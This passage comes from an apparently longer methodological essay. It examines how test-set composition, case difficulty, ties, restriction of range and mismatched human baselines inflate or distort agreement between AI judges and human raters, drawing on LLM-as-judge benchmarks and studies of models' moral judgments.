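The same reasoning applies to an AI judge that decides whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable. A developer who tests the judge on excellent answers from one source and terrible answers from another has in effect run a case-control study. Suppose a person accepts every answer above some level of quality, and the judge applies the same cutoff but misreads quality by a random, normally distributed amount. The judge will agree with the person on about 98 percent of answers that are two standard deviations of that error from the cutoff, and on about 60 percent of answers that are a quarter of a standard deviation from it. These are judge C's two agreement rates.

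Real patients show the effect too. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) studied 366 patients who took a dipstick test for urinary tract infection. The test's sensitivity was 0.92 among the 107 patients whom clinicians thought likely to have an infection. It was 0.56 among the other 259 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.79), so the size of the drop is very uncertain. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe*, a review of 75 studies, rated all 57 case-control studies at high risk of bias in patient selection, because the design leaves out everyone who is "difficult to diagnose".

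The effect is sometimes small. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a 2026 meta-analysis, dropped four studies that had recruited people not suspected of having the disease. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, close to the result from all nine. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* recounts that some authors have responded to the general problem by calling the accuracy of diagnostic tests "unpredictable". Medical reporting guidelines now recommend a more useful response, which is to publish a test's accuracy separately for different groups of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the name "spectrum effect" because the variation between groups is real. It becomes a bias when someone assumes that the figure from one group holds for another.

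### Twenty-one judges on three test sets

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI judges across test sets. In March and April 2026, the researchers tested 21 models from nine providers on three established sets, in 118 runs that produced about 541,000 judgments. In some runs, each model judged every case once, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the labels. In others, they repeated cases several times or swapped the order of the two answers to check whether the verdicts were stable.

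| Test set | Cases | Meaning of the label | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | The chatbot answer that an expert preferred | 0.79–0.85 | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | The answer that is objectively correct | 0.65–0.96 | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | The "chosen" answer in a chosen-and-rejected pair | 0.83–0.96 | 0.62–0.90 |

The judges' rankings by kappa changed sharply between sets. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between one set and another. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on every set.

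Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the 21 kappas on MT-Bench were very close together. Neighbours in the ranking differed by less than 0.01 on average, so a tiny change in kappa could move a judge several places. That cannot explain the largest reversals. Llama was ahead of Minimax by 0.035 on MT-Bench but behind it by 0.43 on JudgeBench. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, were also nearly tied on MT-Bench, with kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46, but had kappas of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench.

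Difficulty alone does not explain these differences. Norman and colleagues describe the three sets as increasingly difficult in the order of the table, but the judges had their highest kappas on the last one, RewardBench. JudgeBench was harder than MT-Bench for weak judges but easier for strong ones. Qwen 3 8B's agreement rate fell from 0.81 on MT-Bench to 0.65 on JudgeBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

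The likely reason is that the labels mean different things. An MT-Bench label records one expert's preference, and another expert might have preferred the other answer, so even an excellent judge will disagree with some labels. JudgeBench includes mathematics and coding problems with a correct answer, which a strong enough model can work out. Norman and colleagues cite this difference in what the sets measure as one cause of the unstable rankings. Another reason kappas are lower on MT-Bench is that they count ties, which the agreement rates leave out.

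The researchers also switched off or restricted step-by-step reasoning in seven of the models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, to keep the comparison even. Reasoning probably helps most with mathematics and code, so a low kappa on JudgeBench may be weak evidence of how one of these models would judge at its usual settings. The study is strong evidence that a judge's rank on one set does not reliably predict its rank on another, but it can't show how much of the change in rank comes from difficulty.

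### The same tasks in easier and harder versions

A cleaner experiment would keep the task fixed and vary only its difficulty. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *AgentJudgeBench* for AI agents that carry out requests by calling software tools. Each record contains a request, a list of 8 to 19 tools and the correct sequence of calls. They rewrote every request in easy, medium and hard versions with increasingly ambiguous wording, but kept the correct sequence the same. Five models then proposed tool calls, and six AI judges scored the proposals on four criteria, such as whether the model had chosen the right tools and put them in the right order.

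Verma and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of a program that checked each proposal against the correct sequence. They tested the program against one human annotator on 120 hard records, and the two agreed on 92.7 percent of the scores. They measured alignment as 100 percent minus the average gap between the judge's score and the program's.

Alignment fell from easy to medium to hard for all 30 combinations of judge and model. For example, when QwQ-32B judged the proposals of Llama 3.3 70B, alignment went from 95.6 to 92.1 to 84.4 percent without the correct sequence shown, and from 96.6 to 93.6 to 87.5 percent with it shown. The step from medium to hard is the better evidence, because validation checks unanimously confirmed that the request had become harder in 93.9 percent of records, compared with only 58.1 percent for the step from easy to medium. Many of the medium versions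 were little more than paraphrases.

Even in this design, correct proposals became rarer as difficulty rose, because vaguer requests also led the models to make more mistakes. The prompt for judges that could not see the correct sequence made full marks the default, and a lenient judge loses agreement as mistakes become more common, even if each mistake is no harder to spot. To test this, Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks. On the hard requests, alignment rose by at most 1 point for proposals from the three strongest models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for those from the two weakest. They conclude that difficulty was the main cause of low alignment for capable models, while for weak models the prompt mattered as well.

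On the hard requests without the correct sequence, the six judges were within about 4 points of each other for every model whose proposals they scored, a narrower spread than JudgeBench found among judges. A harder test set therefore does not necessarily distinguish judges better. If all the judges fail on the same cases, those cases lower every score without changing the ranking.

### What makes a case hard

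People who call a case hard may mean that the options are close together, that people disagree about it, or that the model tends to get it wrong. These properties often occur together, but they affect the agreement rate differently.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) measures difficulty by the gap in quality between two texts. One of its two datasets comes with scores from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning many pairwise choices into a single scale. In this model, if text A is better than text B by a gap g, a person prefers A with probability

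1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

Two people who choose independently, with the same probability p of preferring A, make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)²:

| Gap in quality | Person prefers the better text | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

A judge that always picked the better text would agree with a person on only 73 percent of pairs with a gap of 1. No judge could do better on average, because the rest of the person's choices are unpredictable. Low agreement on close pairs may therefore show nothing about the judge's competence, and adding many such pairs to a test set will bring the scores of good and mediocre judges closer together. *Pair Difficulty Matters* notes that close pairs matter less in areas such as mathematics or code, when answers are verifiably right or wrong and the candidates clearly differ in strength.

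People can also disagree about options that are very different. One answer to a worried patient might be accurate but cold, and another kind but vague. Someone who cares most about accuracy will consistently prefer the first, and someone who cares most about kindness will prefer the second. Collecting more labels would show how many people hold each view but would not produce a single correct verdict.

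A case can be hard for a model even when the options differ greatly in quality and informed people agree. Anyone who knows the solution to a typical mathematics problem can tell the right answer from the wrong one, but a model that cannot solve the problem may have to guess. One sign of this difficulty, which can be detected without human labels, is that the judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap places. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the median judge did so on 9 percent of MT-Bench cases and 17 percent of JudgeBench cases. The rate rose from 8 percent on MT-Bench to 25 percent on JudgeBench for Llama 3.3 70B, but fell from about 4 percent to 2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. By this measure, JudgeBench was harder than MT-Bench for Llama but easier for Gemini and Claude, so neither set can be labeled "easy" or "hard" for all judges.

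When developers clean up a test set, they often drop cases on which the annotators disagreed, because such cases have no clear label. This removes close and contested cases, but unless people and models struggle with the same cases, it doesn't remove the ones that are hard for the model.

### Whether people and models find the same cases hard

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had written of 100 news articles. Eight people, three of them experts, had scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues had 17 open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, score the same summaries on the same scale.

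Raw scores mix several things together. A summary might get a low score because it is bad, because the rater is strict or because high scores are rare on that quality. To separate these influences, the researchers used a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing. It describes the odds that a rater gives a score of c + 1 instead of c:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

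Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the strictness of the rater, δ is how hard it is to get a high score on the dimension (coherence, say), and τ is how hard it is to get from score c to c + 1. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to the human scores and the AI scores, which gave two estimates of each summary's quality.

The fitted model also predicts each rater's score. If it predicts 4 for each of three raters, and they give 5, 4 and 2, their scores differ from the prediction by 1, 0 and 2 points. Cong and colleagues call the average difference, here 1 point, residual hardness. It is high when scores are erratic in ways that neither the summary's quality nor the raters' strictness explains. A bad summary has low residual hardness if everyone gives it the low score that the model predicts.

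Human and AI estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37. For hardness, the correlation was 0.28 when the researchers averaged over the four dimensions of each summary, and 0.15 when they compared each summary on each dimension separately. When they included only the three experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still 0.09 for hardness, so weak models do not fully explain the low agreement on hardness. These larger models ranked summaries much as the experts did, but their scores were erratic on different cases from the experts'.

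The mismatch between models and people was largest for consistency and coherence. Cong and colleagues counted a summary as hard on a dimension if its hardness was above the median for that group of raters. On consistency, 75 percent of summaries were hard for the models and 51 percent for people; on coherence, the figures were 35 and 57 percent. Cong and colleagues suggest that consistency may be hard for models because it requires checking each claim against the article, while coherence leaves more room for people to apply different standards.

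A tester would gain little by keeping only the cases that people find easy. Across all dimensions, 47 percent of the cases in the easier half for people were in the harder half for the models, close to the 50 percent expected if human and AI difficulty were unrelated. A simple classifier, using features such as the length of the summary and the number of digits in it, could partly predict which cases were easy for people but hard for models. It ranked such a case above a case outside this group 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is a modest start for anyone who wants to pass hard cases to people.

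The correlation of 0.15 probably overstates the mismatch. The human estimate of a summary's quality draws on 32 scores, but the estimate of its hardness on one dimension draws on only eight. Fewer scores mean more random error, which pushes a correlation towards zero. The averaged figure of 0.28, which also uses 32 human scores per summary, is closer to the 0.37 for quality, although averaging hides the opposite patterns in consistency and coherence. Cong and colleagues caution that residual hardness can reflect a poor fit of the statistical model as well as real difficulty. The AI judges were also small by 2026 standards, and the study covered only one task. Still, the results are enough to reject the assumption that a case people find easy will also be easy for an AI judge.

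### Human-human agreement on the same cases

People agree more on easy cases, so a human benchmark taken from other cases can make a judge look much better or worse than it is. *MindTailor* (2026), which tested a system for emotional support, compared its AI judges' agreement with the human-human agreement on MT-Bench, which was about 0.81 without ties. MT-Bench contains general chatbot answers, and people may well agree more or less often about emotional support. Against a fixed benchmark of 81 percent, judge C would appear to do better than people on the easy set, where it scores 94 percent, and worse on the hard set, where it scores 71 percent. Neither conclusion would be justified without knowing how often people agreed on those same cases. The problem can also arise within a single study if two people label only a subset of the cases and that subset is easier than the rest.

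Even on the same cases, an AI judge and a person can be compared fairly only if both are measured against the same kind of reference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can check, the judges' average correlation with the mean of the three human scores was 0.519, while individual people correlated with each other at 0.474. This made the judges seem better than a typical person, but their average correlation with one person at a time was 0.418, 12 percent below the human level.

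The arithmetic of averages explains the difference. Put every person's scores on a common scale with a variance of 1, let r be the judge's correlation with one person, and let h be the correlation between two people. When k people's scores are averaged, some of their individual quirks cancel out, and the variance of the average shrinks to (1 + (k − 1)h) / k. The judge's covariance with the average is still r, so its correlation with the average is

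r / √((1 + (k − 1)h) / k).

With r = 0.418, h = 0.474 and k = 3, this comes to 0.519, the figure Mukherjee and colleagues found. The judges' apparent lead over people came entirely from the easier target.

For a fair comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues set one person aside and compared both that person and the judge with the mean of the other two. They report the results as angles, which correspond to correlations of about 0.49 for the judges and 0.55 for the person. Comparing individuals with individuals is also fair, and gives these results for the three qualities that they studied:

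| Quality | Judge and person | Two people | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.530 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.357 | 0.356 |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.364 | 0.349 |

The AI judges came fairly close to the human level of agreement on task quality, but reached only 58 percent of it on linguistic acceptability and 66 percent on hallucinations. On those last two qualities, the AI judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, so agreement among them would have been a misleading substitute for agreement with people. Of the three qualities, Mukherjee and colleagues class only task quality as objective, so the contrast is limited evidence about objective questions in general.

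The same mismatch occurs with yes-or-no verdicts when a study compares its AI judge with a majority vote but its annotators only with one another. The opposite error is to compare each annotator with a majority that includes the annotator's own vote, which inflates the measured agreement for humans.

Even in a fair comparison, a judge can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other, although researchers often call human-human agreement a ceiling, as *BLUEX v2* does. Suppose each person's score is a shared underlying value plus an independent error. A judge that gave exactly the shared value would have a correlation of √h with each person, where h is the correlation between two people. On task quality, h is 0.474, so the judge's correlation would be 0.69. In the Bradley–Terry example, a judge that always picked the better text agreed with a person on 73 percent of pairs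 with a gap of 1, while two people agreed on 61 percent.

A judge that matches the level of human-human agreement therefore does as well as one more person would. Four models in the study by Han and colleagues exceeded that level, which may mean that they make fewer random errors than an individual does. But if people disagree because they hold different views, a model can also exceed it by always giving the most common view. The agreement rate rises in both cases, even though in the second the model never gives the minority's verdict.

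## Why clear-cut moral scenarios produce high correlations

In studies of moral judgment, people and a model often rate the same acts on a scale, for instance from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The researchers then report the correlation between the model's ratings and the average human ratings. That correlation depends heavily on how much the acts differ morally. If half the acts are kind and the other half cruel, almost any model's ratings will correlate highly with the human averages.

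### Spread and correlation

Suppose an AI judge's rating of each scenario is the average human rating plus an error that has nothing to do with that average. Let t be the standard deviation of the human averages across scenarios, which measures their spread, and let e be the standard deviation of the errors. The covariance between the two sets of ratings is t², and the standard deviation of the judge's ratings is √(t² + e²). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

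r = t / √(t² + e²).

With e fixed at 1 point, the correlation changes as follows:

| Spread of the human averages (t) | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |

The judge's errors are the same size in every row. Psychologists call the drop in correlation towards the bottom of the table restriction of range. It is why an entrance exam predicts grades poorly among admitted students, who all did well on the exam. A tester can also exaggerate the spread by picking scenarios only from the two ends of the scale. If the human averages were spread evenly from −4 to 4, t would be about 2.3. If half of them were at −3 and half at 3, t would be 3.

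Some errors also have no effect on correlation. If an AI judge added a point to every rating or doubled them all, its correlation with human ratings would not change.

### A correlation of 0.95

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, July 2023). They took 464 moral scenarios from five published papers, ranging from shouting at a waiter or taking another driver's parking space to rescuing a person from an oncoming car. GPT-3.5 rated every scenario after seeing 16 others as examples, and its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95. By the formula, the spread of the model's errors only has to be about a third of the spread of the human averages to produce this correlation.

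Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict, because they depend on features that a model can easily detect, such as an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim. They also noticed that GPT-3.5 disagreed with people when intuitions conflicted. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, while GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

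Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a later study that compared two models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from the human averages in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. They also used few distinct scores, nine for one model and 16 for the other, compared with 57 distinct human averages. A model that gives the same score to a kind act and a heroic one can still correlate highly with human ratings if the test also includes many cruel acts.

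Ranking models by correlation can also give a different order from ranking them by error. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested four models on 144 scenarios. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, 0.97, but its typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) was 1.0 point, compared with 0.75 points for Qwen-3-32B. Both errors are large compared with the difference between the averages from two random halves of the human sample, which was 0.23 points on average.

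The same study asked GPT-4.1 to predict average answers to 36 survey questions about family values, pooled across 32 countries. Its typical error was half a point on scales such as 1 to 5, or about an eighth of the scale. GPT-5's error of one point on the moral scenarios was also an eighth of the scale, but GPT-4.1's correlation was lower, at 0.68. The average answers to the survey questions were much closer together than the average ratings of the moral scenarios.

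### Thirty scenarios with small changes

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) set out to show that the 0.95 correlation would not hold after small changes to the scenarios. They argued that a language model generalises to text that resembles its training data in wording rather than meaning, so it should respond too little when a few changed words alter the meaning of a sentence.

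The researchers took 30 of the 464 scenarios and wrote a second version of each, as close as possible in wording but different in meaning. A campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones. A person who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him", a change of one letter. The researchers randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the originals or the rewordings. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur (a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments) each rated both versions ten times. In the instructions, the researchers warned both people and models that some behaviours might seem bizarre but were not errors.

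| | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, rewordings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

The last column shows the average distance between a scenario's ratings in the original and new wordings. When the prisoners scenario was reworded, the average human rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. In the beard scenario, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82.

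### How much of the fall comes from reduced spread

Schröder and colleagues treat the fall in correlation as evidence that the models ignored the changes in meaning. But the rewordings also brought the human ratings closer together, and the formula predicts a lower correlation for that reason alone. Their published ratings for each scenario make it possible to estimate how much lower.

The original scenarios are an extreme case of exaggerated range. People rated 16 of them as good and 14 as bad, and none had an average rating between −1.96 and 2.40. Of the 30 reworded scenarios, 29 had averages inside that gap. The standard deviation of the human averages fell from 2.94 on the originals to 1.29 on the rewordings.

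A correlation of 0.99 with a spread of 2.94 implies errors of about 0.42 points. If the errors had stayed that size while the spread fell to 1.29, the correlation would have been 1.29 / √(1.29² + 0.42²), or about 0.95. For GPT-3.5, which started at 0.97, it would have been 0.87. The actual correlations were between 0.46 and 0.64, so reduced spread explains only about a tenth of the fall for three of the models and a fifth for GPT-3.5. If GPT-4o-mini's errors on the originals had been as large as those implied by its correlation of 0.53 at the smaller spread, its correlation on the originals would have been about 0.82.

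This estimate assumes that errors near the ends of the scale are a fair guide to errors in the middle, but the originals contain no evidence about the middle. A judge that gave one fixed score to every act people consider good and another to every act they consider bad would have a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages on the originals, the same as GPT-4o-mini's. Within the 16 good acts, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of about −0.1 with the human averages, so the model did not rank good acts as people did. Within the 14 bad acts it did better, at about 0.56. The overall correlation of 0.99 therefore shows little more than that the model could tell good acts from bad ones.

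A judge this crude would do worse on the rewordings even if it understood them all, because it can't rate an act as only slightly good. The changes in rating are better evidence of another problem, because they compare each scenario with its own earlier version and so aren't affected by the spread of the scenarios. GPT-4o-mini's ratings moved less than a fifth as far as people's. Their average distance from the human average, which is also not a correlation, rose from 0.89 to 2.78 points.

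The model rated eight of the rewordings, but none of the originals, on the opposite side of neutral from people. Some of the human averages for those eight were so close to zero that their sign means little, but four were more than a point away: the prisoners, a trap for rats, a lift door closed on a mosquito, and a runner. The runner originally took a shortcut during a marathon to win, but in the rewording ran on the course to win. People rated the rewording 1.22, while GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.90. Bluntness can't explain the model's rating, because a blunt judge that understood the sentence would have given it a high score.

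Another comparison in the study suggests that some models gained almost nothing from the new wording. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the *original* scenarios had a correlation of 0.52 with people's ratings of the rewordings, and its ratings of the rewordings themselves had a correlation of 0.53. GPT-3.5's correlation was slightly lower with the new wording (0.46) than with the old (0.51). Llama's rose from 0.55 to 0.64 and Centaur's from 0.56 to 0.61, so these two did respond to some of the changes.

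Schröder and colleagues are therefore right that these models often missed changes in meaning, although the fall in correlation from 0.99 to 0.53 is not the best measure of this problem. Readers could judge such results more easily if every study reported the spread of the human averages, the typical error in points, and separate correlations for good and bad acts.

### Confusing scenarios and newer models

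Some of the rewordings are very odd. One person "rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and another offered to help an elderly neighbour paint his dog. People may have rated such acts near the middle of the scale because they didn't know how to judge them. Some may also have misread the changes. Helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection received an average rating of 1.76, which is hard to explain unless many people read "into" as "across".

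In the 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues replied with their own rewordings of 72 of their original scenarios. The new versions changed the harm, the help, the victim's vulnerability or the agent's intention, but still described sensible situations. A sample of 727 people, representative of the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, provided the human ratings. The four models' ratings correlated with these at 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new versions, and their average error did not rise significantly. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored 0.53 on Schröder's rewordings, scored 0.94 on Dillion's.

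People also found Schröder's rewordings more confusing, giving them an average confusion rating of 2.70, against 1.58 for the new set. The models' error was 1.08 points higher on Schröder's rewordings than on the matching originals. The difference shrank to 0.63 points when Dillion and colleagues adjusted for confusion, and to 0.44 when they also adjusted for how much people's ratings varied. They conclude that unstable human judgments probably accounted for much of the models' poor performance.

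This conclusion is too generous to the models. The remaining difference of 0.44 is not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no difference and with one as large as the original. Random variation in the human averages is too small to matter much. In Schröder's study, roughly 187 people rated each version, and their ratings of a typical rewording had a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the average has a standard error of about 0.16 points, while GPT-4o-mini was 2.78 points away from the human average. Adjusting for disagreement among people may also remove some of the real difficulty of the cases, as Dillion and colleagues acknowledge. Confusion is also unlikely to explain the model's errors about the prisoners and the marathon.

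The two sets of rewordings test different abilities. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning but kept the words almost the same, so a model that relied on familiar phrasing would answer wrongly. Dillion and colleagues changed the words along with the meaning, so familiar phrasing was less likely to mislead. GPT-4o-mini's 0.94 is a reasonable estimate for ordinary, clearly written scenarios, and its 0.53 is a reasonable estimate for scenarios that closely resemble a familiar one but mean something else. Neither set is a random sample of the moral questions people ask (see the section on sampling).

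The models in Schröder's study were old when it appeared, and newer ones may well handle small changes in wording better. The 2026 reply included GPT-5, released in August 2025, but reports that model's error on Schröder's rewordings only as part of an average over four models. Neither study tested a model released in 2026, so it is unknown how far the weakness persists in the current leading models.

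### Dilemmas that divide people

Clear-cut scenarios also reveal little about a judge's reasons, because different moral principles condemn the same obvious wrongs. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) asked people and models for a verdict and a rationale on 500 items from ETHICS, an established set of moral test cases. The models often agreed closely with the majority verdict, but even when the verdicts matched, people and models put different weight on considerations such as harm, respect, promise-keeping and desert. Two judges who condemn a theft for different reasons may disagree about a case where those reasons support different verdicts.

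*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) tested models on real-life dilemmas instead of scenarios written by researchers. For each dilemma, it compared a set of human verdicts with an equal number of verdicts from a model. The two matched closely when people largely agreed, but the match became significantly worse as people disagreed more. The paper points out that people probably want advice most in these disputed cases, since they don't need it for clear ones, such as whether it is wrong to steal candy from a toddler. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how models allocate scarce resources, likewise warns that models can appear aligned in unambiguous cases and diverge sharply in contested ones.

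Part of this decline may be arithmetic. Suppose a model always gives the most common human verdict. If 95 percent of people share that verdict, the model's answers differ from the human distribution by 5 percentage points. If only 55 percent share it, they differ by 45 points, although the model sided with the majority both times. Models tend to give the same answer when asked the same question many times. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, 54 percent of GPT-5's repeated answers would have to change to match the distribution of human ratings. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate what share of people would choose each rating, the figure fell to 27 percent. A model's repeated verdicts can therefore make it look less informed about human disagreement than it is. The narrow range of its verdicts still matters when an AI judge must give one verdict per case, because nobody sees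 its estimate of how people would disagree.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) chose ambiguous cases for *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They began with 680 dilemmas from the high-ambiguity part of an existing dataset. Each sets a moral rule, such as "do not kill", against some other good. The researchers then had GPT-4o write variations that stressed the consequences, described the victims' suffering vividly or replaced strangers with family. Dropping unsuitable cases left 302 dilemmas. These are more dramatic than everyday life; in one, the only way to save hostages is to kill a gang's leader.

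For 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people also gave verdicts. Sauter and Schirmer sorted the human and model responses to each into three classes: mostly for breaking the rule, mostly against, or split. The best-matching model from each of six providers agreed with people on between 35 and 65 percent of the dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini matched on the most, 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched on 10. These figures are rough because with only 20 dilemmas, the margin of error around 65 percent is about plus or minus 21 points, and because each person saw only one version of a dilemma, so each human classification is based on roughly 33 people. Still, agreement was far lower than one would expect from the correlations on clear-cut scenarios.

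The variations gave a result similar to Schröder's. People's verdicts shifted most when the dilemma involved family, while most models' verdicts shifted most when the text spelled out the consequences. A model's agreement with people on the basic dilemmas also poorly predicted whether its verdicts would shift as theirs did. OpenHermes, a small open model, had the lowest agreement of the six, 7 out of 20, but its shifts tracked people's most closely for two of the three kinds of variation.

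The number of options also affects measured agreement. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed solution to the usual two choices. Exact agreement with people was modest, with average F1 scores between 0.34 and 0.40 for three OpenAI models. In dilemmas where the model acts as an adviser, GPT-5 chose one of the new options in 80 percent of the cases where people did, but it chose an original option in only half of the cases where people did. A test with only the two original choices could not have revealed this preference for the new options.

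Even a difficult dilemma becomes easier when someone has already removed the irrelevant facts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (*Discerning What Matters*, 2025) took 12 vignettes from four published sources and had 590 people compare responses by six models with responses by members of the public. The models did as well as the public or better on every aspect of moral reasoning the researchers asked about. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details. On these, several models were significantly worse than people at identifying which facts mattered. The experiment measured the quality of reasoning, not agreement on verdicts, but a judge that overlooks a relevant fact is likely to get some verdicts wrong.

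Most published evidence comes from easier tests. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully curated scenarios.

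## Which cases are labelled and which are counted

After choosing test cases, researchers decide which ones people will label and which verdicts will count towards the agreement score. They may have people label only the cases that another model has flagged, and they may leave out ties, cases that a judge declined to assess, or cases that people disagree about. Leaving out only the ties raised GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 19 percentage points.

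### Ties on MT-Bench

In MT-Bench, people and an AI judge compare two chatbot answers and either pick the better one or call a tie. Zheng and colleagues report that, on the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66 percent of all 1,343 votes and on 85 percent of the 859 votes in which neither side called a tie. The well-known figure of more than 80 percent agreement leaves out ties. Random verdicts would match a third of the time when ties are counted and half the time when they are not.

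We can calculate how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts on the votes left out from the two rates. It matched them on about 886 votes overall, including about 730 of the votes without ties. That leaves 156 matches among the 484 votes left out, or about a third. By the same calculation, two experts did no better, agreeing with each other only about 27 percent of the time when at least one of them called a tie.

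A tie also meant different things for the experts and for GPT-4. The experts had instructions to use the tie button sparingly, and they could skip up to five questions if they didn't feel confident. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Leaving out ties therefore removes the pairs on which GPT-4's verdicts conflicted, and the answers in these pairs tend to be close in quality. In a separate test, GPT-4's verdicts were consistent on 98.8 percent of pairs when the answers came from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5 percent when they came from GPT-3.5 and Claude, which are similar in strength.

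Differences between judges shrink as well. Zheng and colleagues compared three AI judges with the votes of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots:

| Judge | Agreement, all votes | Agreement, no ties | Share of votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

GPT-4 leads the other judges by at least 10 points when ties count, but by only 3 or 4 when they don't. Excluding ties leaves each judge with a different set of votes, and the judges that most often called a tie or gave inconsistent verdicts have the smallest sets.

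Researchers also differ on whose ties to leave out. Zheng and colleagues dropped a vote if either the human or the AI judge called a tie. Norman and colleagues tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench and two other sets. They dropped only the cases that people called ties, so an AI judge's ties on the remaining cases count as disagreements.

The choice of which cases to count can reverse a ranking of judges. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1 with a method that scores answers by the key facts they contain. GPT-4.1 picked the same winner as people in 2,298 comparisons and the opposite winner in 1,102. The fact-based method picked the same winner in 1,862 and the opposite one in 817. If only the ties called by people are left out, both methods are measured on the same number of cases, and GPT-4.1 is ahead because it has more matches. If ties called by the methods are left out too,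 the fact-based method is ahead, with 69.5 percent agreement against 67.6. GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4.25 percent of the single-turn comparisons, so it picked a winner in many cases where the fact-based method did not, and was often wrong.

### Why 85 percent agreement came with a kappa of 0.48

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report agreement rates 34 to 41 points higher than the kappas. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. In their account, a judge with 85 percent agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

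These numbers don't fit together. With an agreement rate of 0.85 and a chance level of one third, kappa would be

(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78.

A kappa of 0.48 would require a chance level of 0.71, which is impossible if people use the three labels equally often, as Norman and colleagues describe. The chance level is then one third, however often the judge uses each one.

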